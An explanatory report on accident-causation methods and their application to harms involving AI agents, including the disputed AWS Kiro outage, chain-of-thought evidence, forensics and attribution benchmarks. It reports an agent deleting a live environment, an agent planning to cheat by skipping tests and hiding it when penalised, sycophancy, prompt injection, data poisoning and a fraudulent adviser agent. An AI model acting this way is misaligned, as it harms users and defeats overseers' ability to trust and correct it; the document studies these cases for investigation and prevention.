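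Hindsight distorts answers to the but-for question less than answers to the question that usually follows, which is whether someone should have foreseen the harm. Whether the *Nanticoke* would have caught fire with a new gasket depends on how gaskets and hot metal behave, not on what anyone foresaw. But an investigator who knows about the fire is a poor judge of whether the engineer should have realised the danger. Analysts can avoid much of the problem by keeping the two questions separate and recording what each person could see at each moment.

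### Asking which controls failed

Systemic analysts think investigators who conclude with "human error" have stopped too early. Dekker (2017), a safety scientist who writes guidance for investigators, contrasts an old view, in which error is the conclusion of an investigation, with a new view, in which it is the starting point and the investigator finds out how people's tools, tasks and workplaces led to it. Dekker counts "managerial deficiencies" as a label for human error, so an investigator who blames a manager instead of an operator is still taking the old view.

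The psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model was an influential step in this direction. The analyst lists the defences between a hazard and a victim, and pictures each as a slice of cheese with holes in it. Some holes are active failures, which are mistakes or violations by people close to the accident. Others are latent conditions left by earlier decisions. The accident happens when the holes line up, and the analyst explains how each one got there. In the warehouse example, the slices are the rule closing the aisle, the light barrier and the robot's vision model. Switching off the barrier was an active failure, and testing the model only on people standing up created a latent condition.

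Critics call this picture too simple and sequential, while its defenders say it already contains the main ideas of systems theory. One difficulty is that a row of separate slices does not show how defences affect one another. If the supervisor switched off the barrier because she trusted the robot to see people, then the vision model, itself a defence, helped to make the hole in the barrier.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built her model around such interactions. STAMP treats safety as a problem of control. Each level of a system, from a machine to a regulator, receives instructions from the level above and sends back information about what is happening. An accident occurs when these loops fail to keep the system within safe limits, even if no part has broken. CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is the procedure for applying the model to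 an accident:

1. State the hazard and the limit that should have held. In the warehouse, the robot must not move while a person is in the aisle.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what was supposed to enforce that limit, with the instructions and feedback between them.
3. For each controller, find out what it did, what information it had, and why its action seemed right at the time.
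4. Look for flaws in the whole structure. Here, nobody else could find out that the barrier was off.
5. Recommend changes to the structure, such as a robot that will not start unless the barrier is on.

The approach explains behaviour that otherwise looks stupid, and its recommendations can prevent accidents very different from the original. But critics complain that it can implicate everyone without ranking the causes. If harm occurred, some control must have failed, so the analyst will always find one. In practice, the findings are uneven. *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019), a review of systemic analyses, found more contributory factors at the lower levels, among equipment, staff and operating processes, than higher up. This may be because accident reports contain more evidence about equipment and staff than about ministries.

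Systemic analysts can reply that ranking causes is a job for courts, and that people who want to prevent accidents should rank remedies by how much future harm each would avoid. That works if somebody ranks the remedies, but an organisation that receives forty unranked recommendations may simply adopt the cheapest.

### Different methods on one accident

In *Systems-based accident analysis methods*, Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter analyzed an accident in New Zealand's Mangatepopo gorge, where six students and their teacher drowned on a guided walk. They used three methods: AcciMap diagrams, STAMP, and HFACS, a scheme based on Reason's model that sorts errors and their background into fixed categories. The outputs differed significantly, although all three methods count as systemic. The researchers recommended a modified AcciMap with failure categories suited to each field.

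Stanton and colleagues compared methods on the Tempe crash and preferred AcciMap, partly because it met six of seven principles of how accidents happen. But the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen devised both the method and the principles, and the researchers found AcciMap's success unsurprising. They rated the methods' practicality using their own expertise. They also thought AcciMap's lack of built-in categories could make different analysts' results less consistent, and later tests confirmed this.

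Safety researchers sum up how methods shape findings as "what you look for is what you find". A group that included Erik Hollnagel, a leading systemic thinker, examined accident investigation manuals. All the manuals assumed that accidents result from chains of causes, though complicated ones, and the causes that investigators found reflected this assumption. Organisations then tended to treat each cause as a specific problem to fix. According to an article from IChemE, the chemical engineers' institution, investigators rarely recognise the model behind their method.

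An investigation method can also determine the balance of causes in a report in advance. Hollnagel and Speziali (2008) surveyed methods for the Swedish nuclear regulator in *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods*. Sweden's nuclear industry had used the same method since the 1990s, and it required equal attention to human, technical and organisational factors. Investigators who follow that instruction will probably report all three kinds of factor, whatever the accident.

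The comparison of manuals could show which assumptions investigators start from, but not how much a different manual would change their findings. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, a small study of the *Sewol* ferry disaster in South Korea, gives a rough measure by comparing four independent analyses of the sinking. The causal factors identified by two analysts using STAMP-CAST overlapped by 65 per cent, and those identified by two using AcciMap overlapped by 38 per cent. Between the two methods, the overlap was as low as 8 per cent. The 65 and 38 per cent figures each come from a single pair of analyses. Some of the gap between methods may also be due to vocabulary, since AcciMap produces a map of decisions and STAMP-CAST a list of control failures.

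### How far analysts agree

In the much larger study of 30 safety professionals, two researchers ran day-long workshops in Queensland in October 2020. Participants learned three systemic methods, practised each on a ferry disaster, and then had an hour per method to analyse the Tempe crash alone. They returned four weeks later to analyse it again. The researchers compared each person's two analyses, and also compared the second analyses of ten experienced participants with one another.

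Simple percentages would have made agreement look better than it was. With 37 factors, an analyst can draw 666 possible links between pairs. Suppose two analysts each draw 40 links and have 14 in common. They agree about 614 of the 666 pairs, or 92 per cent, but mostly because neither drew anything there. The researchers used a correlation coefficient that allows for this:

(H × CR − FA × M) / √[(H + FA)(H + M)(CR + FA)(CR + M)]

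H is the number of links that both analysts drew, FA is the number that only the first drew, M is the number that only the second drew, and CR is the number that neither drew. A perfect match scores 1 and an unrelated pair scores 0. The two analysts in the example score 0.31, but the researchers wanted at least 0.8.

| Method | Task | Two analysts (median) | Same analyst, four weeks apart (mean) |
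|---|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | Place 37 factors on eight levels and link them | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| AcciNet | Match 35 factors to a network of 19 tasks and classify them | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| STAMP-CAST | Match 17 factors to a control structure and classify them | 0.49 | 0.47 |

Analysts using AcciMap were less consistent about what a factor had led to than about the level where it belonged, such as the company or the regulator. An analyst's first diagram contained on average 76 per cent of the same placements as the second, but only 36 per cent of the same links. Between two analysts, the typical figures were 57 and 27 per cent.

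STAMP-CAST produced the most agreement between people, which the researchers attributed partly to its ready-made control structure and simple categories. It also had about half as many factors to place, which may have made agreement easier. Two analysts' results with it matched about as closely as one analyst's results a month apart, so much of the variation may be inconsistency rather than lasting differences of opinion. With AcciMap, people agreed with themselves more than with one another, which suggests that they saw the crash differently.

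These scores may be too high for real investigations, because the researchers supplied factors that investigators would normally have to find. They may also be too low, because most participants were new to the methods and had only an hour. Official investigators have months, though not always much training. *Accident Analysis Benchmarking Exercise* (Allford and Wood, 2021) describes a 2012 workshop of European chemical safety inspectors, many of whom felt they knew little about investigation methods.

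Different methods lead people to different causes, but the choice of method does not explain why one person using the same method draws different causal links a month later. Hindsight is a separate problem because it pushes everyone who knows the outcome in the same direction, so a team could agree closely and still overrate how foreseeable the accident was. Combining several analyses collects more true causes but also more false ones, unless the team keeps only the causes that several people found independently.

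### How lay people assign cause to AI

Jurors and newspaper readers judge accidents without any formal method. Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five online experiments, reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, on how people in the UK and the US divide causation between humans and AI. Participants read a short story in which somebody hacks bank accounts and causes financial losses, then rated from 0 to 100 how much each party had caused the outcome.

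| Story | Human's rating | AI's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human tells AI to hack accounts, and it does | 82 | 62 |
| Human tells AI to make money, and it chooses to hack | 51 | 80 |
| AI chooses both the aim and the hacking | 48 | 78 |
| AI tells human to hack accounts, and the human does | 83 | 57 |
| AI tells human to make money, and the human chooses to hack | Over 90 | Under 30 |

Participants mostly picked whoever had chosen the harmful act. When both the human and the AI had gone along with it, they picked the human, whether the human had given the order or carried it out. The but-for test alone doesn't explain their judgments. In the first story, they thought the losses would have been about equally unlikely without the human as without the AI, yet they rated the human 20 points higher as a cause.

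The way the system was described also affected the ratings. In one experiment, the researchers retold the second story with the AI split into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The human's rating fell from 51 to 25, although the human had done nothing different. As with the fault percentages at Key Largo, one party's share depends partly on how many causes someone lists for the other. Trained analysts may be subject to the same effect when they use a chart that divides the software into six components but shows the operator as one box.

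All five experiments used versions of one invented story with every fact stated, so they show little about how people judge a real accident from partial evidence. Carro and Lagnado summarise earlier research, which had mixed results. In studies of self-driving cars, people blamed humans less than the system, but they blamed a robot less than a human for the same decision on a farm.

### The moral crumple zone

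The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that blame for an automated system's failure often falls on a nearby human who had little control over it. She called this person the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but this person absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the pilots of Air France flight 447 in 2009. The similar idea of a "liability sink" concerns who has to pay.

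The experiments only partly support Elish's argument. Participants favoured the human as the cause when both the human and the AI had done wrong. But when the user had asked only for money, participants blamed the AI more. In a version where the user also left the AI unsupervised and its developer had skipped safety tests, they rated the developer about as highly as the AI, and the user's rating fell. This is nearly the opposite of a crumple zone. However, participants learned about the developer's failure at the same time as the user's. After a real crash, the public usually hears about the driver on the first day and about the company's testing months later, if at all. None of the stories included a person whose job was to watch the machine and step in, the typical victim of the effect she described.

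Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, warn that treating an algorithm as responsible shields the engineers and executives behind it. They think the public's anger at AI is still useful to investigators. Complaints that nobody understands a system suggest a lack of transparency, and complaints that staff could not overrule it suggest a loss of human control over decisions. Killoran and Park have not tested whether such complaints lead investigators to the right causes, and people can be wrong about why a system failed them.

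The main example is a lawsuit over nH Predict, an algorithm that families say the insurer UnitedHealth used to deny care to elderly patients. The families allege that the company knew the tool was wrong 90 per cent of the time. The company denies wrongdoing and says the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every decision. If the families' allegation is true, an investigator who blamed only the algorithm or only the reviewers would overlook the managers who kept the tool in use.

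## Harm done by AI agents: a disputed outage and the methods for tracing causes

In February 2026 the Financial Times and Amazon disagreed about what had caused an outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. The newspaper's sources attributed it to an AI agent, a model that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with tools, such as editing files or running commands. Amazon attributed it to the engineer using the agent. Outsiders could not settle the matter because only Amazon had access to any record of the agent's actions.

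### Kiro and the deleted environment

According to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes in mid-December 2025. The tool determined that it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the set-up in which a service runs. A system that shows customers their AWS spending was then interrupted for 13 hours. Four people familiar with the matter gave the newspaper this account.

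Amazon told the newspaper that this was "user error, not AI error". It said Kiro asks for authorisation by default before acting, and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". In a public reply the next day, Amazon blamed "misconfigured access controls". It added that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries.

Both accounts can be true. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions, and the engineers did not need the second person's approval that is normally required. Narrower permissions would have blocked the deletion, and a smaller repair by the agent would have avoided the harm that day even with the broad permissions. The permissions and the agent's action were therefore both but-for causes, like the switched-off light barrier and the vision model in the warehouse, so evidence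 for one does not rule out the other.

Amazon also argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. A person could have deleted the environment, but that does not show that a person sent to fix the same problem would have done so. The company said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures, and a general rate of mistakes would not show what happened in December.

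After the outage, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* suggests that these safeguards cast some doubt on the claim of user error. The safeguards are weak evidence either way, because a second reviewer can catch a person's mistake as well as an agent's.

The two sides also disagree about the facts. The newspaper's sources described a second outage involving an older tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon first told the newspaper that "both instances" were user error and that the second had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". A day later it called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Amazon's two statements are consistent if the second incident happened elsewhere in the company, but in a fuller statement, which The Decoder printed, AWS said that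 the new safeguards followed "these events", in the plural.

Outsiders have not seen Amazon's internal review of the December outage, so they cannot check what the engineer asked Kiro to do, whether Kiro requested authorisation, or whether anybody saw the plan to delete before it ran. They also cannot check how long the outage lasted, as Amazon called it "brief" without giving a figure. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and some Amazon employees doubted the company's push for 80 per cent of its developers to use AI for coding every week. Amazon also has an interest in the dispute, because it sells Kiro to other companies.

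### Bad advice from an AI tool

A similar argument followed in March 2026, after four serious incidents in a week on Amazon's retail website. Fortune (2026) reported that one of them kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reported that a briefing note for an engineers' meeting described a "trend of incidents" over recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Fortune, citing the Financial Times, reported that someone had quickly deleted the reference to AI.

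Amazon responded that AI-written code had caused none of the outages and that only one had involved AI tools. It said the cause of that outage was "unrelated to AI", then explained that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

If the engineer would not have made the mistake without the advice, the tool was a but-for cause. Amazon's wording makes sense only if "the cause" means whatever let the mistake spread, which Amazon said was a weakness in its own systems. That weakness may well be the best thing to fix, but a count of AI-related outages based on Amazon's stated causes would leave this one out, even though it involved AI.

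### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026 several large organisations had outages within a week, and many people suspected AI. The explanations below come mainly from *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report by Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026).

| Organisation and date | Official explanation | Evidence about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 11 or 12 November | Hidden defect in an earlier network fix | Microsoft said AI and agents were not the cause |
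| Federal Aviation Administration, 13 November | Network malfunction | None published |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | Software bug affecting internal hardware | Anonymous claims only |
| Apple, 17 November | Internal update | None published |
| National Security Agency (NSA), 17 November | Maintenance, after which some systems did not restart | AI had helped to find the flaws that staff were patching |

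Microsoft gave the most detail. Spiker (2026), in *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*, reports that the faulty software began rolling out in July and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. It failed when traffic rose while server capacity was reduced. Microsoft's tests missed the defect because its laboratories used a different mix of traffic and less powerful machines. An analyst could name the defect, the traffic, the capacity or the testing as the cause without contradicting Microsoft's account.

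Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested that AI was directly involved. In Edwards (2026), *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages*, he repeats a technology expert's idea that programs that write and repair their own code could set off a chain of changes in older systems. He offered no evidence that this had happened in any of the outages, and the aviation agency's failure began in its old equipment.

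A more plausible link is indirect. In October, AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, and organisations hurried to install fixes. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that this patching had left some NSA systems unable to "come back up". *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) cites a source familiar with the outage who said Clayton was right.

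The Washington Sun went further, citing three anonymous sources who said that banks and the NSA had told Congress that such patches caused the outages. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) repeated the claim. Crosscheck's fact-check, *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026), objected that official explanations from the aviation agency, JPMorgan and the NSA contradicted the Sun's report. The objection is sound for the aviation agency and JPMorgan but weak for the NSA, because the NSA's phrase "scheduled routine maintenance" can include installing patches, and Clayton had said that the maintenance did include this.

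Even at the NSA, whether AI caused the outage depends on what would have happened without it. If AI had not found the PHP flaws in October, the agency would probably not have been patching them that week. But a human researcher might have found them later and prompted the same patches, or an attacker might have found them first. AI may have changed the date of the outage, or caused a small harm while preventing a larger one. Nobody has published evidence that distinguishes these possibilities.

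### What agents add to the difficulty

The Dutch risk model produced one score, and the software in Uber's test car chose among a few ways to steer and brake, but a coding agent may take dozens of steps on a single task. A mistake in the third step may do no damage until the fortieth, and every step in between can be sensible given that mistake. An investigator who looks only at the last action might see a deletion command, for example, and miss that the agent had earlier misread a file and concluded that deletion was safe.

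One company may train an agent's model, another may write the software that connects it to tools, and a third may deploy it. Each company holds part of the record and has a reason to look for the fault in another company's part. When agents instruct one another, a false statement by one can also pass through several others before any harm occurs.

Agents also vary from run to run because models usually pick each word partly at random and suppliers can change a hosted model without notice. The same request may lead to a careful repair one day and a deletion the next, so one successful test does not rule out the agent as a cause.

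Finally, an agent's written account of its reasoning, known as a chain of thought, can be excellent evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an OpenAI agent under evaluation whose chain of thought showed a plan to cheat by skipping tests of its code. The same research found that when developers penalised models for such thoughts, the models could learn to hide the behaviour. An investigator therefore has to check the chain of thought against the record of commands.

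### Which factors to look for and which records to keep

Ezell and colleagues, who work at Harvard and the Centre for the Governance of AI, adapted methods from aviation and industrial safety into a framework for AI agents. They sort causes into three kinds. System factors are fixed before the agent starts work. They include its training data, the developer's standing instructions and the software that connects the model to its tools (the "scaffolding"). Contextual factors are specific to the task, such as a vague request, excessive permissions or a web page with hidden instructions that hijack the agent (prompt injection). Cognitive errors are the agent's failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly, and they occur closest in time to the harm.

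Each factor is a hypothesis that needs a particular record to test it. Applied to the Kiro outage, with possible causes made up for illustration, the framework gives a list like this:

| Kind of factor | Possible cause | Record that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training that favoured clean rebuilds over small repairs | Training documents, or access to the model for tests |
| System | Scaffolding that failed to display a request for approval | The scaffolding code and its logs |
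| Contextual | An instruction that did not mention that the service was live | The engineer's prompt |
| Contextual | Permission to delete the environment | Access settings on that day |
| Cognitive | Mistaking the live service for a test copy | The log of actions, with the chain of thought |

Public databases of AI incidents rarely contain any of these records, because reporting is voluntary and companies consider prompts and chains of thought sensitive. Ezell and colleagues therefore separate what every incident report should include from what developers and deployers should keep and give to investigators on request.

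Like other systemic methods, the framework can produce many contributing factors without ranking them. Even people with all the records may be unable to identify a system factor. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company had the model, the data and every earlier version, but it was not certain of the cause. It thought that several training changes, each apparently beneficial, might have caused the flattery in combination.

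The kinds of factor can also be hard to tell apart. Ezell and colleagues recommend putting a factor in whichever category best helps to identify a fix. That is sensible for prevention, but Amazon could use the same rule to list the outage under permissions alone, because it chose to fix permissions.

### What an investigator can establish with full, partial or no access

The records investigators can obtain limit the causes they can find. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) sets out three levels of access.

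| Access | What the investigator has | What the investigator can establish | Typical investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ("white-box") | The model, its training data and its running records | Whether training or tampering produced the behaviour | The model's maker |
| Partial ("grey-box") | Prompts, logs, tool calls and documents the agent consulted, but not the model's internals | The order of events, and probable causes among the parts within reach | A company using another firm's model |
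| None ("black-box") | Inputs, outputs and timing | How the system tends to behave, with low confidence about why | A regulator or outside expert |

Their running example is an imaginary financial adviser, an AI agent that begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. Someone may have poisoned its training data, corrupted a document it consulted or injected a prompt. A model update or a weak check on transactions could also be responsible. The firm that deployed the agent can search its documents and logs, but it would need the model's maker to test for poisoned training data. A regulator with only the outputs might build a substitute model that behaves similarly and study that, without knowing how closely the substitute resembles the original.

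These investigators could each file an accurate report and still name different causes. Suppose a document was corrupted and poisoned training data made the model trust it. The firm would find the document and might reasonably stop looking, while the maker would find the poisoned data. The regulator would then have trouble telling whether the reports described one failure or two.

Investigators with more access to the evidence also tend to be less independent. The maker has the most access and the most at stake, while the regulator has the least of both. The NTSB had a similar problem with Tesla's records in the Williston crash investigation. According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, there is still no standard procedure for a model's supplier to disclose evidence to outsiders.

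Delay also destroys evidence. The most direct record of why a model acted is its input text and the numerical state of its network at that moment, and systems rarely store either for long. Logs last longer, and training records longer still. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise collecting the shortest-lived evidence first. They also point out that an outsider cannot verify which version of a hosted model was running on a given day, which affects every later test.

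### Using models to find the culprit

An agent's trace can be too long for a person to read closely, so researchers have asked other models to do it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, published in 2025 by researchers at Penn State, Duke and other institutions, introduced the best-known test, the Who&When benchmark. The benchmark consists of records of teams of agents that failed at a task. People labelled each record with the agent responsible and the step where it made the decisive error, and a model acting as judge has to name both.

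The best judges picked the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in 14.2 per cent, according to Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*. Those scores are for models from 2025. Some newer methods train a model on records into which researchers have inserted known faults, and others change a single step and check whether the task then succeeds.

Du and Chen, at Duke, object to asking a judge to name one culprit, as well as to the scores. Such a judge cannot answer correctly when two errors were each enough to cause the failure, when the problem was a warning that nobody sent, or when nobody was at fault. Du and Chen built a benchmark, CulpaBench, from patterns in public records of real robot accidents, and included some of the accidents themselves. The models acting as judges always named someone. Participants in Carro and Lagnado's experiments, by contrast, could give every party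 a low rating.

Their alternative, Audita, works from signed records. Each agent signs every message it sends and lists the earlier messages it was acting on, so a later forgery or deletion is detectable. When something goes wrong, Audita first discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome. It then applies Halpern's definition of a cause to what remains, and grades each cause by

1 / (number of causes that must change together + number of other facts held fixed).

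A cause scores 1 if removing it alone would have prevented the harm. The software bug and the short circuit in the warehouse example each score one half, because the harm disappears only if both change. At AWS, the permissions and the agent's deletion would both score 1. Unlike the jury's percentages at Key Largo, these scores are not shares of a total, so they need not add up to 1.

When teams of models solved school mathematics problems, Audita cut the judges' error in assigning responsibility to about a third. On CulpaBench it recovered the correct responsibility exactly and blamed nobody for the true accidents. Du and Chen wrote the benchmark, planted the correct answers and designed Audita, so the perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. It shows that Audita applies its definition correctly to known accident patterns, but not that investigators would accept that definition.

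Du and Chen also show why a high grade should not settle blame. A malicious agent could follow the rule "do harm only if the innocent agent has sent me a message", which would make the innocent agent's message a but-for cause of the harm, with a score of 1. Audita therefore finds an agent culpable only if it also broke a duty registered beforehand. This protects agents that follow the rules, but it makes the verdict depend on who wrote them. If nobody at AWS had registered a rule against deleting a live environment without approval, Kiro would be cleared, and "not AI error" would be correct by that standard.

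### Rerunning the agent

Investigators can sometimes rerun an agent on the same task with one thing changed, whereas they cannot put a driver back on the same road in the same state of mind. In an invented version of the Kiro outage, an investigator runs the agent 100 times in each of three set-ups, using a simulated copy of the service.

| Set-up | Runs in which the agent deletes the data |
|---|---|
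| Same model, same permissions as on the day | 60 |
| Same model, correct permissions | 0 |
| Another model, same permissions as on the day | 5 |

Both the permissions and the model were causes, since changing either one prevents all or nearly all of the deletions. The differences are too large to be due to chance. Based on 100 runs of each set-up, the true deletion rate is probably between 50 and 70 per cent for the original, below 4 per cent with correct permissions, and between 2 and 11 per cent with the other model.

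If the simulation is accurate, the chance that the other model would have left the data intact in the one outage that actually happened is at least 92 per cent. This figure is the excess fraction, (60 − 5) / 60, which is a lower bound, as it was for the warehouse injuries.

Correcting the permissions prevents 60 deletions and changing the model prevents 55, but these figures are a poor basis for ranking the permissions first. Correct permissions would give zero deletions with any model, however reckless, because they make deletion impossible. That result is evidence that the control works, but it doesn't measure how badly the agent behaved. The 55 depends on which model the investigator picked as a substitute. If the substitute deleted the data in 30 runs, the original would look much less unusual, and the Shapley rule from the Key Largo case would attribute 45 of the 60 deletions to the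 permissions and 15 to the model, instead of 32.5 and 27.5.

A company that wants to prevent a repeat should still correct the permissions first, because that is cheap and works for every model. These reasons would be just as strong if the reruns had shown that the agent was ten times more destructive than its rivals.

At AWS, a second engineer would normally have had to approve the change. The reruns do not include people, so they cannot show whether that engineer would have read the plan carefully or just clicked "approve". To test that, an investigator would need real engineers who did not know they were being tested.

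The method also rests on assumptions that are often false in practice:

- The model is the same version. If the supplier has updated or withdrawn it, the reruns test a different system.
- The investigator has the original inputs, including the prompt, the standing instructions and every file and message that the agent read.
- The simulated environment responds as the real one did. If the copy lacks the fault that the agent was trying to repair, the agent has no reason to delete anything.

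Stored inputs are enough for a rerun until the agent runs a command it did not run during the original incident. The record contains no reply to that command, so the simulation has to generate one. The simulation must also let other agents in the system react to the change. Deleting one program's orders from the record of the flash crash, for example, could not show what would have happened without them, because other traders could have traded differently.

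Repeating a run exactly is harder still. According to Du and Chen, it requires fixed model weights, the same random choices, and runs done one at a time on an otherwise idle server, because processing several requests together slightly changes the arithmetic. With a hosted model, an investigator can only repeat the run many times and report how often an outcome occurs. Audita's guarantees also assume that nobody steals a signing key and that all influence between agents passes through the recorded channel, which is not the case if an engineer gives an instruction by telephone.

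### Duties to report incidents and keep records

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules. It requires systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to log events automatically, and companies must generally keep those logs for at least six months. Under Article 73, the maker of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authorities, normally within 15 days and sooner after a death. The EU has since moved to postpone many of the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026.

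Under Article 73, the maker must report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, with the 15 days as the outer limit. A company that sincerely believes an outage was "user error, not AI error" could conclude that it has nothing to report. The low threshold reduces this danger, but the company still makes the first judgement. Until it has informed the authorities, the maker also may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This protects the evidence an investigator would need for reruns.

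Ezell and colleagues found that a 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asked companies to report the "chain of events" behind an incident and analyse its root causes. The EU had not explained how to do the analysis or which records to use. Given how much trained analysts differ on the Tempe crash, two companies could follow the instruction faithfully and produce reports that nobody can compare.

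A 2025 California law requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It covers extreme events, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The outage of a cost-tracking service in mainland China was far below that threshold, neither law covered it, and Amazon could choose how much of its review to publish.
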